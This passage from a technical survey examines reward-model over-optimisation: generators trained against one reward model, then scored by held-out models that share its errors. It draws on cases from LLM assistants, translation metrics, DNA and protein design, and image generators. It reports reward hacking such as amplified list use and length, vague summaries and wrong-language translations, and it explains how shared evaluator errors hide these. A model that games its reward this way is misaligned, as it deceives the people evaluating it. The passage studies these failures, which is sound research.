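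| Task and reward model size | Unselected sample | Chosen sample, scored by selector | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M, best of 64 | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Reddit summaries, 3B, best of 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Assistant replies, 220M, best of 32 | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
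| Assistant replies, 3B, best of 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

For Reddit summaries and 3-billion-parameter models, the gain was 2.21 on the selector's own scores. It was 89% as large on scores from models with the same pretraining as the selector, and 76% as large on scores from models with different pretraining. The gap did not disappear in larger models. These figures are averages over many pairings of selector and scorer, and it is reasonable to compare them because all three kinds of score start from the same value for an unselected sample.

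The formula gives a rough estimate of how shared pretraining affects $\rho$. In the same row, the selector's score exceeds that of models with the same pretraining by 0.25 and that of models with different pretraining by 0.53. Each gap should be $(1-\rho)$ times the same overstatement, so $1-\rho$ is about half as large for models that share pretraining. If $\rho$ were 0.5 between models with different pretraining, it would be roughly 0.77 between models with the same pretraining. The data don't determine either value, because nobody measured the true quality of the chosen summaries. Even the models with different pretraining had the same architecture and learned from the same human comparisons, so the missing 24% is probably only part of the overstatement.

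The choice of seed also affected which outputs a user would have received. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining gave their highest score to the same Reddit summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models with the same pretraining and about 6% for random choices. As a generator was trained against one reward model with reinforcement learning, the rankings that different reward models gave to its summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

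### Two evaluators, two verdicts

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained generators with T5-XXL, a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons. It was the most accurate of their reward models and picked the preferred Reddit summary 79.5% of the time.

T5-XXL detected severe over-optimisation when the training reward model was small. With a single 220-million-parameter training reward model, reducing the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average T5-XXL score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78. With a 3-billion-parameter training reward model, the same change raised the score from 0.79 to 1.73, which looks like an improvement.

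For the generators trained against 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers also used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, as an LLM judge. They sampled eight verdicts for each pair of answers in each order and took the majority. This evaluation showed more reward hacking than the one with T5-XXL, and its win rates fell as the generators moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator fitted to the same preference data can overestimate performance.

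The disagreement shows that at least one evaluator was wrong about the heavily trained generators, but it doesn't prove that T5-XXL was wrong. PaLM 2 also makes errors, and no human readers settled the question. Correlated error is still the more natural explanation, because T5-XXL learned from the same comparisons as the training rewards and rated the generators more favourably than PaLM 2 did.

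### Habits that all the reward models rewarded

The researchers also read the outputs and found five patterns that reinforcement learning had amplified. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained a list, with about the same share among preferred and rejected answers. For three of the five reward models they examined, generators trained against that reward model included a list in roughly half of their answers. So did a generator trained against the average of all five.

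The Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length under the averaged reward, and the passages copied from the post also doubled. The comparisons slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. In the news task, where the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

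A panel of these same reward models would also have given the habits high scores in evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models fitted to the same data tend to disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from those data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still lists response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that generators exploit.

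### What averaging several held-out models adds

An evaluator can score outputs with several held-out models and average the results. The expected overstatement of the average is the average of the models' expected overstatements. If each model has $\rho = 0.5$ with the training reward, the expected overstatement for the best of 16 is 0.62 whether the evaluator uses one model or averages a hundred.

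Averaging does reduce the dependence on which evaluator someone happens to pick. One reward model may have an unusual liking for closing summaries and another for exclamation marks. If a generator has such a habit, it will show it on prompt after prompt, so adding prompts doesn't cancel the error, but adding reward models with different quirks does. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's error as $c + u_j$, where all members share $c$ and $u_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. For $J$ models, the variance of the averaged error is

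$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

where $\rho$ is now the error correlation between members of the panel. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the variance falls from 1 for a single model to 0.625 for four and 0.55 for ten, but never below 0.5. Another way to express this is the effective number of independent models, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, which is 1.6 for four models and can't exceed 2 however many the evaluator adds.

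Comparing the panel's scores also cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member adds 2 points to any answer with a list, the scores are the same as if lists really made answers 2 points better. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that moving any amount from the shared error into the true quality leaves every score and every disagreement unchanged. Disagreement within a panel is still a useful warning, but confirming that the panel is right when its members agree requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check.

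### Averaging inside the training reward

Most experiments with ensembles average reward models to build a better training reward rather than for evaluation. In the best-of-16 example, selecting with the average of five models whose errors correlate at 0.5 raises the expected quality from 1.25 to 1.40 and lowers the overstatement from 1.25 to 0.84. The averaged score still overstates quality because it is the training reward, so a fair evaluation needs models from outside the ensemble.

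Eisenstein and colleagues found, as the formula predicts, that an ensemble works better when its members are more varied. They used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, and T5-XXL compared the picks with the starting generator's summaries. Picks by single 3-billion-parameter models won 85.3% of these comparisons. Picks by averages of five models won 87.3% when the five shared the same pretraining and 90.0% when their pretraining differed.

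*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model both to label the comparisons and to measure the results, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Their ensembles contained five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. With noisy labels, best-of-n selection on the average score still over-optimised. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented this up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Both rules lower the scores of outputs on which the members differ, so they cannot catch an error that all five share. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

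### Measurements from 2026

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found the same divergence between training and held-out scores when they trained small generators with PPO on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and human preferences. With a single reward model built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the training reward generally rose throughout, while the score from a held-out 13-billion-parameter model rose early and then collapsed. The held-out score revealed the failure even though the evaluator had been fitted to the same preference data. Their method, which merges several specialised components into one reward model, kept the held-out score higher, but that score also declined after its peak.

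Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real reward models provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured each model's error against another reward model instead of against true quality. Any mistake in that reference model looks like a mistake shared by all four scorers. If the scorers' errors were independent and the reference model's error were as large as theirs, this method would still produce a correlation of 0.5.

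The rankings of two held-out reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, then, answers that one model scored highly tended to score low under the other. Low error correlation is therefore not enough to make a good evaluator, since a model with poor judgement can also disagree with the training reward. The generators in these tests were small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

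*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured error correlation against trusted labels, though for LLM judges instead of reward models. An error meant picking the wrong answer from a pair. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompting styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, although they come from three different companies. When one of these frontier models was paired with an open model, the correlation was only 0.07.

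A high correlation between judges is less of a concern when they are accurate. These three make few errors, so the bias they share may be smaller than that of a panel of weaker, more independent judges. On the same comparisons, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven that was equivalent to far more independent judges. Both the size of the errors and their correlation matter, as in the formula.

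Public reward models with different names may also be closely related. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes INF Tech's 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose training data derive from the 80,000 comparisons behind Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used smaller model. *AdaJudge* (2026) lists another, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, that builds directly on a Skywork reward model. A developer who trains against one of these models and evaluates with another is using separate networks that rely on overlapping human judgements.

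## What happens when the second reward model resembles the first?

A held-out reward model can make most of the same errors as the training reward even when the two share no training examples. Two cases, in DNA design and machine translation, are well documented because researchers could compare the held-out score with other kinds of measurements.

### Two predictors of enhancer activity

Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise gene activity, and gene therapy developers want ones that work strongly in a chosen cell type. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on about 700,000 DNA sequences, each 200 letters long, with laboratory measurements of how active each one was in human cells. They then fine-tuned it with DRAKES, a method that backpropagates a reward through the generator's sampling steps.

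The reward was a network's prediction of a sequence's activity in HepG2, a human liver cell line. Wang and colleagues trained two such predictors, each on enhancers from a different half of the human chromosomes. One supplied the training reward, and the other only evaluated the results. Both used the Enformer architecture and started from the same pretrained weights. Both looked reliable on ordinary sequences. Their predictions for enhancers from each other's chromosomes had correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 with the laboratory measurements.

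The researchers also used several measures that didn't depend on either predictor. A separate classifier, trained on data from a different kind of experiment, predicted whether the DNA would lie in accessible chromatin, meaning it is open enough for proteins to bind, as an active enhancer should be. The researchers then counted every three-letter combination in the generated sequences and correlated the counts with those in the most active 0.1% of real sequences. They similarly compared the frequencies of known protein-binding motifs.

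| Generator | Held-out predictor | Accessible | Three-letter correlation | Motif correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 | 0.249 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.065 | 0.212 |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 | 0.911 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 | 0.557 |

The run without a KL penalty has the best score on the held-out predictor but does worse on every other measure in the table. Sampling noise doesn't explain its lead of 0.83, since scores varied by less than 0.1 between random seeds. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to over-optimisation. They explain that the two training sets were still very similar after splitting by chromosome, because different chromosomes contain many analogous regions. The shared starting weights may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

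The held-out score was even more clearly misleading for classifier guidance, which steers the original generator with the training predictor's gradients. Guidance raised the score from 0.17 to 3.30, but the accessibility classifier accepted none of the resulting sequences, and their composition was no closer to that of real enhancers than before.

Nobody tested the sequences from the unpenalised run in cells, so we can't be sure they are less active. A low three-letter correlation shows that a sequence is unusual, but an unusual sequence could still work. The independent measures can also conflict. When Wang and colleagues backpropagated through 25 sampling steps instead of 50, accessibility rose to 95.9% but the three-letter correlation fell to 0.569. The case against the unpenalised run is strong because accessibility, composition and motifs all got worse.

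### The same design in later DNA papers

Researchers have continued to evaluate DNA generators with paired Enformers. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two on disjoint parts of the same data to avoid data leakage, and kept one as the evaluator. A disjoint split prevents the evaluator from memorising the training reward's examples, but the two networks can still learn the same mistakes from similar examples, as the earlier experiment showed. Lee and colleagues also used the accessibility classifier to detect over-optimisation.

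*D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reused the two predictors from the DRAKES experiment to test a method that steers a generator without retraining it. The paper compared this method with a similar one, SVDD-PM, at about the same computing time per sequence. The held-out predictor scored the new method at 6.19 and SVDD-PM at 6.04, a difference of about 2%. The accessibility classifier accepted 91.7% of the sequences from the new method and 39.8% of those from SVDD-PM. Almost all the visible difference between the methods therefore came from the classifier, which is separate from the two Enformer predictors.

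Wu and colleagues also varied the training reward while keeping the evaluator fixed. They steered the same generator with an Enformer, a convolutional network and a simpler multilayer perceptron, and scored all the results with the held-out Enformer. The scores were 4.49 with the Enformer, 2.20 with the convolutional network and 1.54 with the perceptron, compared with 0.37 without steering. The gains from the two non-Enformer networks are good evidence that steering did something besides exploit Enformer's peculiarities. The gain from the Enformer may be larger because it is a better guide, or because the evaluator overrates sequences that another Enformer selected, and scores from one evaluator aren't enough to tell which. Scoring all three sets with a held-out convolutional network as well would help, because any advantage from shared architecture would then go to the sequences steered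 by the convolutional network.

### A protein test in which the scores tied

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on proteins. The generator took the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and produced an amino-acid sequence meant to fold into it, with predicted stability as the reward. The evaluator was trained on the full set of stability measurements, including proteins missing from the data behind the predictor used as the reward.

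For proteins, however, the held-out predictor removed most of the false advantage of the run without a KL penalty. The training predictor scored that run at 0.833 and the run with a penalty at 0.702, while the held-out predictor scored them at 1.108 and 1.095, which is a tie given the variation between seeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that proteins differ from one another more than enhancers do, so predictors trained on different proteins differ more than predictors trained on different enhancers.

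But the unpenalised run was much worse than a tie would suggest. The researchers used ESMFold, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, to check whether the designs folded as intended. With the KL penalty, 91.8% of the sequences came within 2 ångströms of the target shape. Without it, only 34.1% did, and the median deviation was 7.3 ångströms. The held-out predictor nonetheless rated every sequence from that run as more stable than the natural protein. Both stability predictors take the target shape as an input and neither checks whether the sequence would adopt it, so training them on different proteins can't remove this error.

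### Choosing translations with a metric

Machine translation researchers have long scored translations automatically. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF measure how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference translation (chrF counts short runs of characters). Newer ones such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are networks trained to predict human ratings, so they are reward models in the sense used here. Developers now use these networks to filter training data, tune translation systems and select outputs.

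Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the resulting evaluation problem metric interference. It occurs when the metric used to evaluate a system's outputs, or a related metric, also influenced those outputs. They call the interference direct when a metric selects the final outputs, and indirect when it influences the system's weights through training data or tuning.

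Their main example of direct interference is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system draws a set $C$ of candidate translations of a sentence $x$. It then treats the candidates as stand-ins for the missing reference and chooses the one that agrees best with them on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(x, y, y').$$

Here $M(x,y,y')$ is the metric's score for translation $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. If most candidates translate a word as "bank" and one translates it as "shore", the one with "shore" will usually score low. MBR resembles best-of-n, except that each candidate's score also depends on the other candidates.

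Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and selected among them with different metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. For English to Chinese, they obtained these scores:

| Evaluation metric | Greedy | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
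| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, as expected. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, although they were not used for selection, while chrF and BLEU fell by about 3.5 and 4.3 points. BLEURT fell slightly in this translation direction but rose in the other three tested. A developer who excluded COMET from the evaluation would therefore report an improvement with MetricX but a loss with chrF.

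Indirect interference was weaker. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected by different metrics from a pool of 10 million. For English to Chinese, each of the three selecting metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But for English to German, the data selected by CometKiwi produced the best model according to nearly every metric, including xCOMET. Filtering with CometKiwi also beat random selection on all metrics in all four directions, so the filtering probably improved the translations.

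### Which sentences cause the disagreement

A system's average score can hide how metrics come to disagree, so Pombal and colleagues compared individual sentences. They first compared Tower's 7-billion-parameter version with its 70-billion-parameter version, both using greedy decoding, so no metric had influenced the improvement. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of the sentences. When they instead compared the 7-billion-parameter version with and without COMET selection, agreement fell to about 63%, and many sentences moved into the group where COMET rose and chrF fell.

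The distortion also affected sentences on which chrF didn't change, where COMET still rose by almost 2 points. A system-level gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time, according to an earlier study of how metric differences relate to human preferences. Pombal and colleagues point out that this conversion can't be trusted once COMET has selected the outputs.

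When the comparison was repeated with BLEURT as the selector, COMET's scores again rose without a matching rise in chrF, though by less. The error-correlation formula predicts this partial removal of bias.

Pombal and colleagues ran a more direct test using human ratings from the 2024 shared task, an annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They compared translations from GPT-4 and from Tower-v2, which had entered with COMET-based MBR decoding, with translations from four systems that hadn't used COMET. They found the same kind of distortion between COMET and the human scores as between COMET and chrF.

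The competition's preliminary ranking shows how similarity between reward models can distort a leaderboard. The organisers combined MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, neither of which Tower had used to select its translations. Tower ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic scores but not on the human ones, so using two held-out metrics was evidently not enough to correct the ranking.

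### When wording overlap is the wrong check

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found evidence that chrF and BLEU are not always right when they disagree with the neural metrics. They drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. They then evaluated the chosen translations with other metrics. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages for each model size.

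The annotators confirmed the gains. With the 7-billion-parameter model, their average rating rose from 44.7 for a single translation to 67.4 for the best of 1,024. That was higher than the 60.2 they gave to single translations from a model twice as large, even though the smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words). A good translation can use different words from the reference, which lowers its score on overlap metrics.

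For English to Icelandic, the drop in chrF++ reflected a real problem. The models wrote poor Icelandic, and as the number of candidates grew, all the neural metrics rose while chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. In an example from Tan and colleagues, CometKiwi scored a garbled Icelandic translation at 0.30, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates received 0.80 and was almost entirely in Chinese. This is probably because CometKiwi builds on a multilingual network and compares the translation with the English source. A good Chinese translation matches the source's meaning, and the score doesn't adequately penalise the wrong language. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the neural metrics used for evaluation also failed to detect this problem.

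They also reproduced a system that uses reinforcement learning with a larger CometKiwi model as the reward. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than the original Qwen model on three held-out neural metrics for English to Chinese. xCOMET, for example, rose from 73.6 to 78.0, but BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. Choosing the best of eight translations from the original model gave an xCOMET score of 77.0 and a BLEU score of 35.8, so a similar xCOMET gain was possible without losing overlap with the reference translations. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much the reinforcement learning improved quality, if at all. The 3-billion-parameter version scored lower than its starting model on all the held-out metrics, so the neural metrics did detect that failure.

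### Can the score be corrected?

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct COMET's scores without human judgements, using a method called MINTADJUST. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on translations that no metric had selected. The forest learned to predict each translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. For the system that had used COMET for selection, they then replaced the actual COMET scores with the forest's predictions. Each prediction estimates the COMET score of a translation that has similar scores on the other metrics but that no metric had selected.

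The other metrics are distorted too, which is a weakness of the method. The researchers hope these distortions are smaller and partly average out, but the method can't remove an error that raises all the metrics it uses the way a real improvement would.

To test it, they measured how well each metric ranked Tower against other systems in the 2024 competition. Their measure compares how confidently one system can be placed above another based on people's judgments and on the metric's scores. It gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the two rankings are opposite and both have full confidence.

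| Metric | All pairs with Tower | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Over all pairs, the correction improved on COMET by 0.0001. Against the strongest systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), the gain was 0.007, based on at most 32 pairs and only one system that had used COMET for selection. A variant trained on outputs from all the other systems, using only metrics with access to a reference translation, reached 0.866 over all pairs. But it was the best of 18 variants scored on the same human data, which probably inflates its advantage.

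The uncorrected scores are more informative. MetricX wasn't used to select the translations, yet it ranked Tower no more accurately than COMET did. chrF, which works least like COMET, was by far the least accurate, so being different from the training reward again didn't make a metric accurate.

### Where shared errors come from

It helps to split a reward model's error into three parts:

$$e_j = b + s_j + t_j.$$

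The part $b$ would remain even if the developer trained this kind of network on unlimited labels from the same source. The part $s_j$ comes from the particular examples that happened to be in the training set, and $t_j$ from the random seed. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds share $b$ and $s$. Two models trained on separate random halves share only $b$, so their error correlation is

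$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(t)}.$$

Suppose the three variances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation is then 0.8 between models that differ only in seed and 0.5 between models trained on separate halves. With ten times as many labels, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ falls to about 0.03, and the second correlation rises to 0.68. Both models are more accurate, but they share a larger fraction of their remaining error. A larger data set therefore doesn't make a split safer. The two enhancer predictors each had hundreds of thousands of measurements, so chance differences between their training sets probably contributed little.

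Several things can contribute to $b$:

- **The people or instruments behind the labels.** If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, every part of the data set contains that preference. A laboratory test with a systematic error has the same effect on predictors of DNA activity.
- **The range of outputs in the data.** Two models fitted only to short answers can both overrate long ones, as in the earlier length example.
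- **A larger model that produced the labels.** Two data sets may have different names, prompts and publishers, but if the same language model judged the answers in both, reward models trained on them will learn its errors. The gold-model experiments are an extreme case.
- **The base network.** If a pretrained network represents two outputs almost identically, a reward model built on it will have trouble scoring them differently, whatever labels it learns from. Several image reward models also share a base network.
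- **The architecture and its inputs.** The protein predictors illustrate this, because both took the target shape for granted.

Before choosing an evaluator, a developer should compare each candidate's data, labelling model and base network with those of the reward model used in training.

### Degrees of separation

The cases so far suggest a rough order, from the smallest separation between training reward and evaluator to the largest:

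| What differs | What can still be shared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Labels, base network, architecture | T5 reward models with the same pretraining |
| Pretraining seed | Labels, architecture, type of pretraining text | T5 reward models with different pretraining |
| Half of the data | Source of labels, range of outputs, base network | The two enhancer predictors |
| Network, but not the type of labels | Annotators' habits, range of outputs | COMET and MetricX |
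| Network and source of judgement | Preferences common to many people and models | T5 reward models and PaLM 2 as a judge |
| Kind of measurement | Few errors, but perhaps a different goal | Activity predictor and accessibility classifier |

Nobody has measured error correlation at every step, so the order is only a rule of thumb. No experiment described here compares using a new pretraining seed with using a new half of the data. A developer can also make both changes by fitting a different base network to a separate half of the data.

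The measures in the bottom row are the most independent but also the most likely to measure something other than true quality. Accessible DNA isn't necessarily active, and an excellent translation can share few words with the reference. Such measures are more useful for flagging possible problems than for replacing the held-out score. If MetricX rises and chrF stays level, the developer has little reason to worry. If MetricX rises while chrF drops sharply, she should have people read some of the translations before reporting a gain, because both the Japanese and the Icelandic outcomes are possible.

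### Estimating the error correlation

Two reward models' scores can correlate because both models rate good outputs highly or because both make the same errors, so the correlation alone isn't enough to show whether they share errors. Pombal and colleagues found that the translation metric COMET had a correlation of 0.67 with chrF and only 0.56 with CometKiwi, but selecting translations with COMET raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores.

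Separating them requires human judgements, though a few hundred outputs can be enough for a useful estimate. One procedure is as follows:

1. Choose about 300 prompts. For each one, draw two outputs at random from a pool that contains samples from the original generator, partly trained versions and the final version.
2. Put the two outputs in random order and ask two separate panels how much better or worse the first is than the second. Average the ratings within each panel.
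3. Calculate the same difference with each reward model. Taking differences cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.
4. Calculate the correlation $c_{12}$ between the two models' differences, and the correlations $c_1$ and $c_2$ between each model's differences and the human ones.

The error correlation is then the partial correlation, which is what remains of the agreement between the models after accounting for quality:

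$$\hat\rho = \frac{c_{12} - c_1 c_2}{\sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}}.$$

Human ratings are noisy, and the noise lowers $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the evaluator ignores this, she will mistake some shared recognition of quality for shared error. With two panels, she can correct for the noise by dividing $c_1$ and $c_2$ by the square root of the correlation between the panels' averages. Suppose $c_{12}$ is 0.70, both reward models have a correlation of 0.50 with a panel's ratings, and the panels have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Dividing 0.50 by 0.8 gives 0.625, and the estimated error correlation is then 0.51, compared with 0.60 without the correction.

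The mixed pool in step 1 matters because a correlation measures only variation. If all the outputs came from the final generator and both reward models overrated every one by 2 points, the error would be constant and would not affect the correlation. Including outputs from before and during training makes the error vary across the pool, so the calculation can detect it. The calculation still can't detect an error that rises and falls in proportion to quality, because the formula treats it as sensitivity to quality.

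If the panels only say which output is better, the evaluator can count mistakes instead. Suppose each reward model picks the wrong output in 60 of 300 comparisons. If the mistakes were independent, both models would be wrong in about 12. If both are wrong in 30, the correlation between their mistakes is 0.375. This correlation can't be substituted for $\rho$ in the formula for continuous errors. Mistaken human verdicts also push it upward by making both models look wrong at once.

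With 300 prompts and an estimate near 0.5, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08. Uncertainty in the human correlations widens the interval, so a range from 0.4 to 0.6 is more realistic. The evaluator can check this range by repeatedly resampling the prompts and recalculating the estimate. In the best-of-16 example with $\rho = 0.5$, the training reward exceeds the held-out score by 0.62. With that gap, the held-out score is too high by about 0.41 if the true correlation is 0.4 and by about 0.93 if it is 0.6.

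The human ratings also directly measure how far each reward model overstates the current generator's improvement, which is the better use of them for a single evaluation. Estimating $\rho$ is worthwhile when a team will use the same pair of reward models many times. The team should re-estimate it when the generator's outputs change noticeably.

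## How are image generators scored with held-out reward models?

Papers on image generators often print the training reward and the held-out scores side by side in one table, so readers can see how far a gain carries over. Researchers typically fine-tune a generator on one or a few public scorers and report its results on several others. These seven are common choices:

| Scorer | What it learned from | Base network |
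|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Web images and their captions, with no human ratings | CLIP, unchanged |
| Aesthetic score | People's ratings of single images | CLIP, with a small network on top |
| PickScore | Choices between two images by users of a web app | CLIP, large version |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators' choices between images for the same prompt | CLIP, large version |
| HPSv3 | Over a million comparisons, including newer generators and photographs | Qwen2-VL |
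| ImageReward | Rankings by trained annotators | BLIP |
| UnifiedReward | A mixture of existing preference data for images and video | LLaVA-OneVision |

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIPScore measures the similarity between the two vectors, so it mainly reflects how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore and HPSv2.1 make the same kind of comparison after further training on people's choices. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an image of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt was "a dog" or "a cat". BLIP is another network for images and text, while HPSv3 and UnifiedReward build on much larger vision-language models.

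The seven scorers are not all independent. Four of them rely on CLIP. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 have different base networks, but they are successive versions of the same project, developed by overlapping research teams.

### Cross-reward generalization

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "cross-reward generalization" for training on one scorer and evaluating on another. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the aesthetic score and evaluated it with ImageReward. They also trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, then swapped the two.

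Their plots put the training reward on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical axis. Over-optimisation appears as a held-out score that falls, or rises only slowly, as the training reward increases. This layout lets readers compare methods at the same training reward instead of after the same number of steps. Otherwise, a method that learns slowly might seem to avoid over-optimisation only because it has not optimised very far. For example, updating DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, more often made it learn faster but worsened over-optimisation.

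Zhang and colleagues found that their method, which also assigns rewards to the intermediate steps of image generation, kept higher held-out scores than DDPO and a backpropagation method in all three pairings. The advantage persisted on prompts naming animals absent from training.

A slow rise in the held-out score is harder to interpret than a fall. The aesthetic score and ImageReward measure partly different things, so a real improvement in appearance might raise ImageReward only a little. The other two pairings use PickScore and HPSv2, which share a base network and may overrate the same images, so the held-out score could rise without a real improvement.

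### The standard protocol

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a protocol in *Flow-GRPO* that several later papers follow. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) with GRPO, which compares each image with others generated for the same prompt. In separate experiments, they used GenEval, PickScore, or the accuracy of text rendered in the image as the training reward.

They then generated images for DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts such as "A bird scaring a scarecrow", and scored them with several reward models. The task score below comes from separate test prompts for each task, and the other columns come from DrawBench.

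| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 | 22.37 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 | 21.79 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 | 22.44 |
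| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 | 23.53 |

Before training, SD3.5-M scored 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text rendering. Training raised both scores above 0.9, with or without the KL penalty. All four DrawBench scores fell without the penalty, but only the aesthetic score fell with it, and by less.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early. With the penalty, their generator reached about the same task score and produced better images, though training took longer. Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for language models. The two experiments used different generators, rewards and algorithms, so neither result is enough to predict what a KL penalty will do in a new setting.

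Training on PickScore raised every other score in the table even without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the evaluation metrics. The last two rows are therefore a weaker test than the GenEval and text-rendering rows, whose training rewards are quite different from a model of human preference. The PickScore run without a penalty also lost most of its visual diversity, which scores for single images do not measure.

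### How other scorers exposed a text-rendering reward

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, repeated the text-rendering experiment and evaluated the results with five scorers. The training reward depends on how many single-character edits would turn the text in the image into the requested text:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{characters requested}},\ 0\right).$$

The reward depends only on how accurately the generator writes the requested text. If a sign should read "OPEN" and the generator writes "OPFN", one of four characters is wrong and the reward is 0.75. After 600 training steps without a KL penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but all five other scores had fallen. A separate run trained on GenEval gave a more mixed result.

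| Scorer | Original | Trained on text rendering | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
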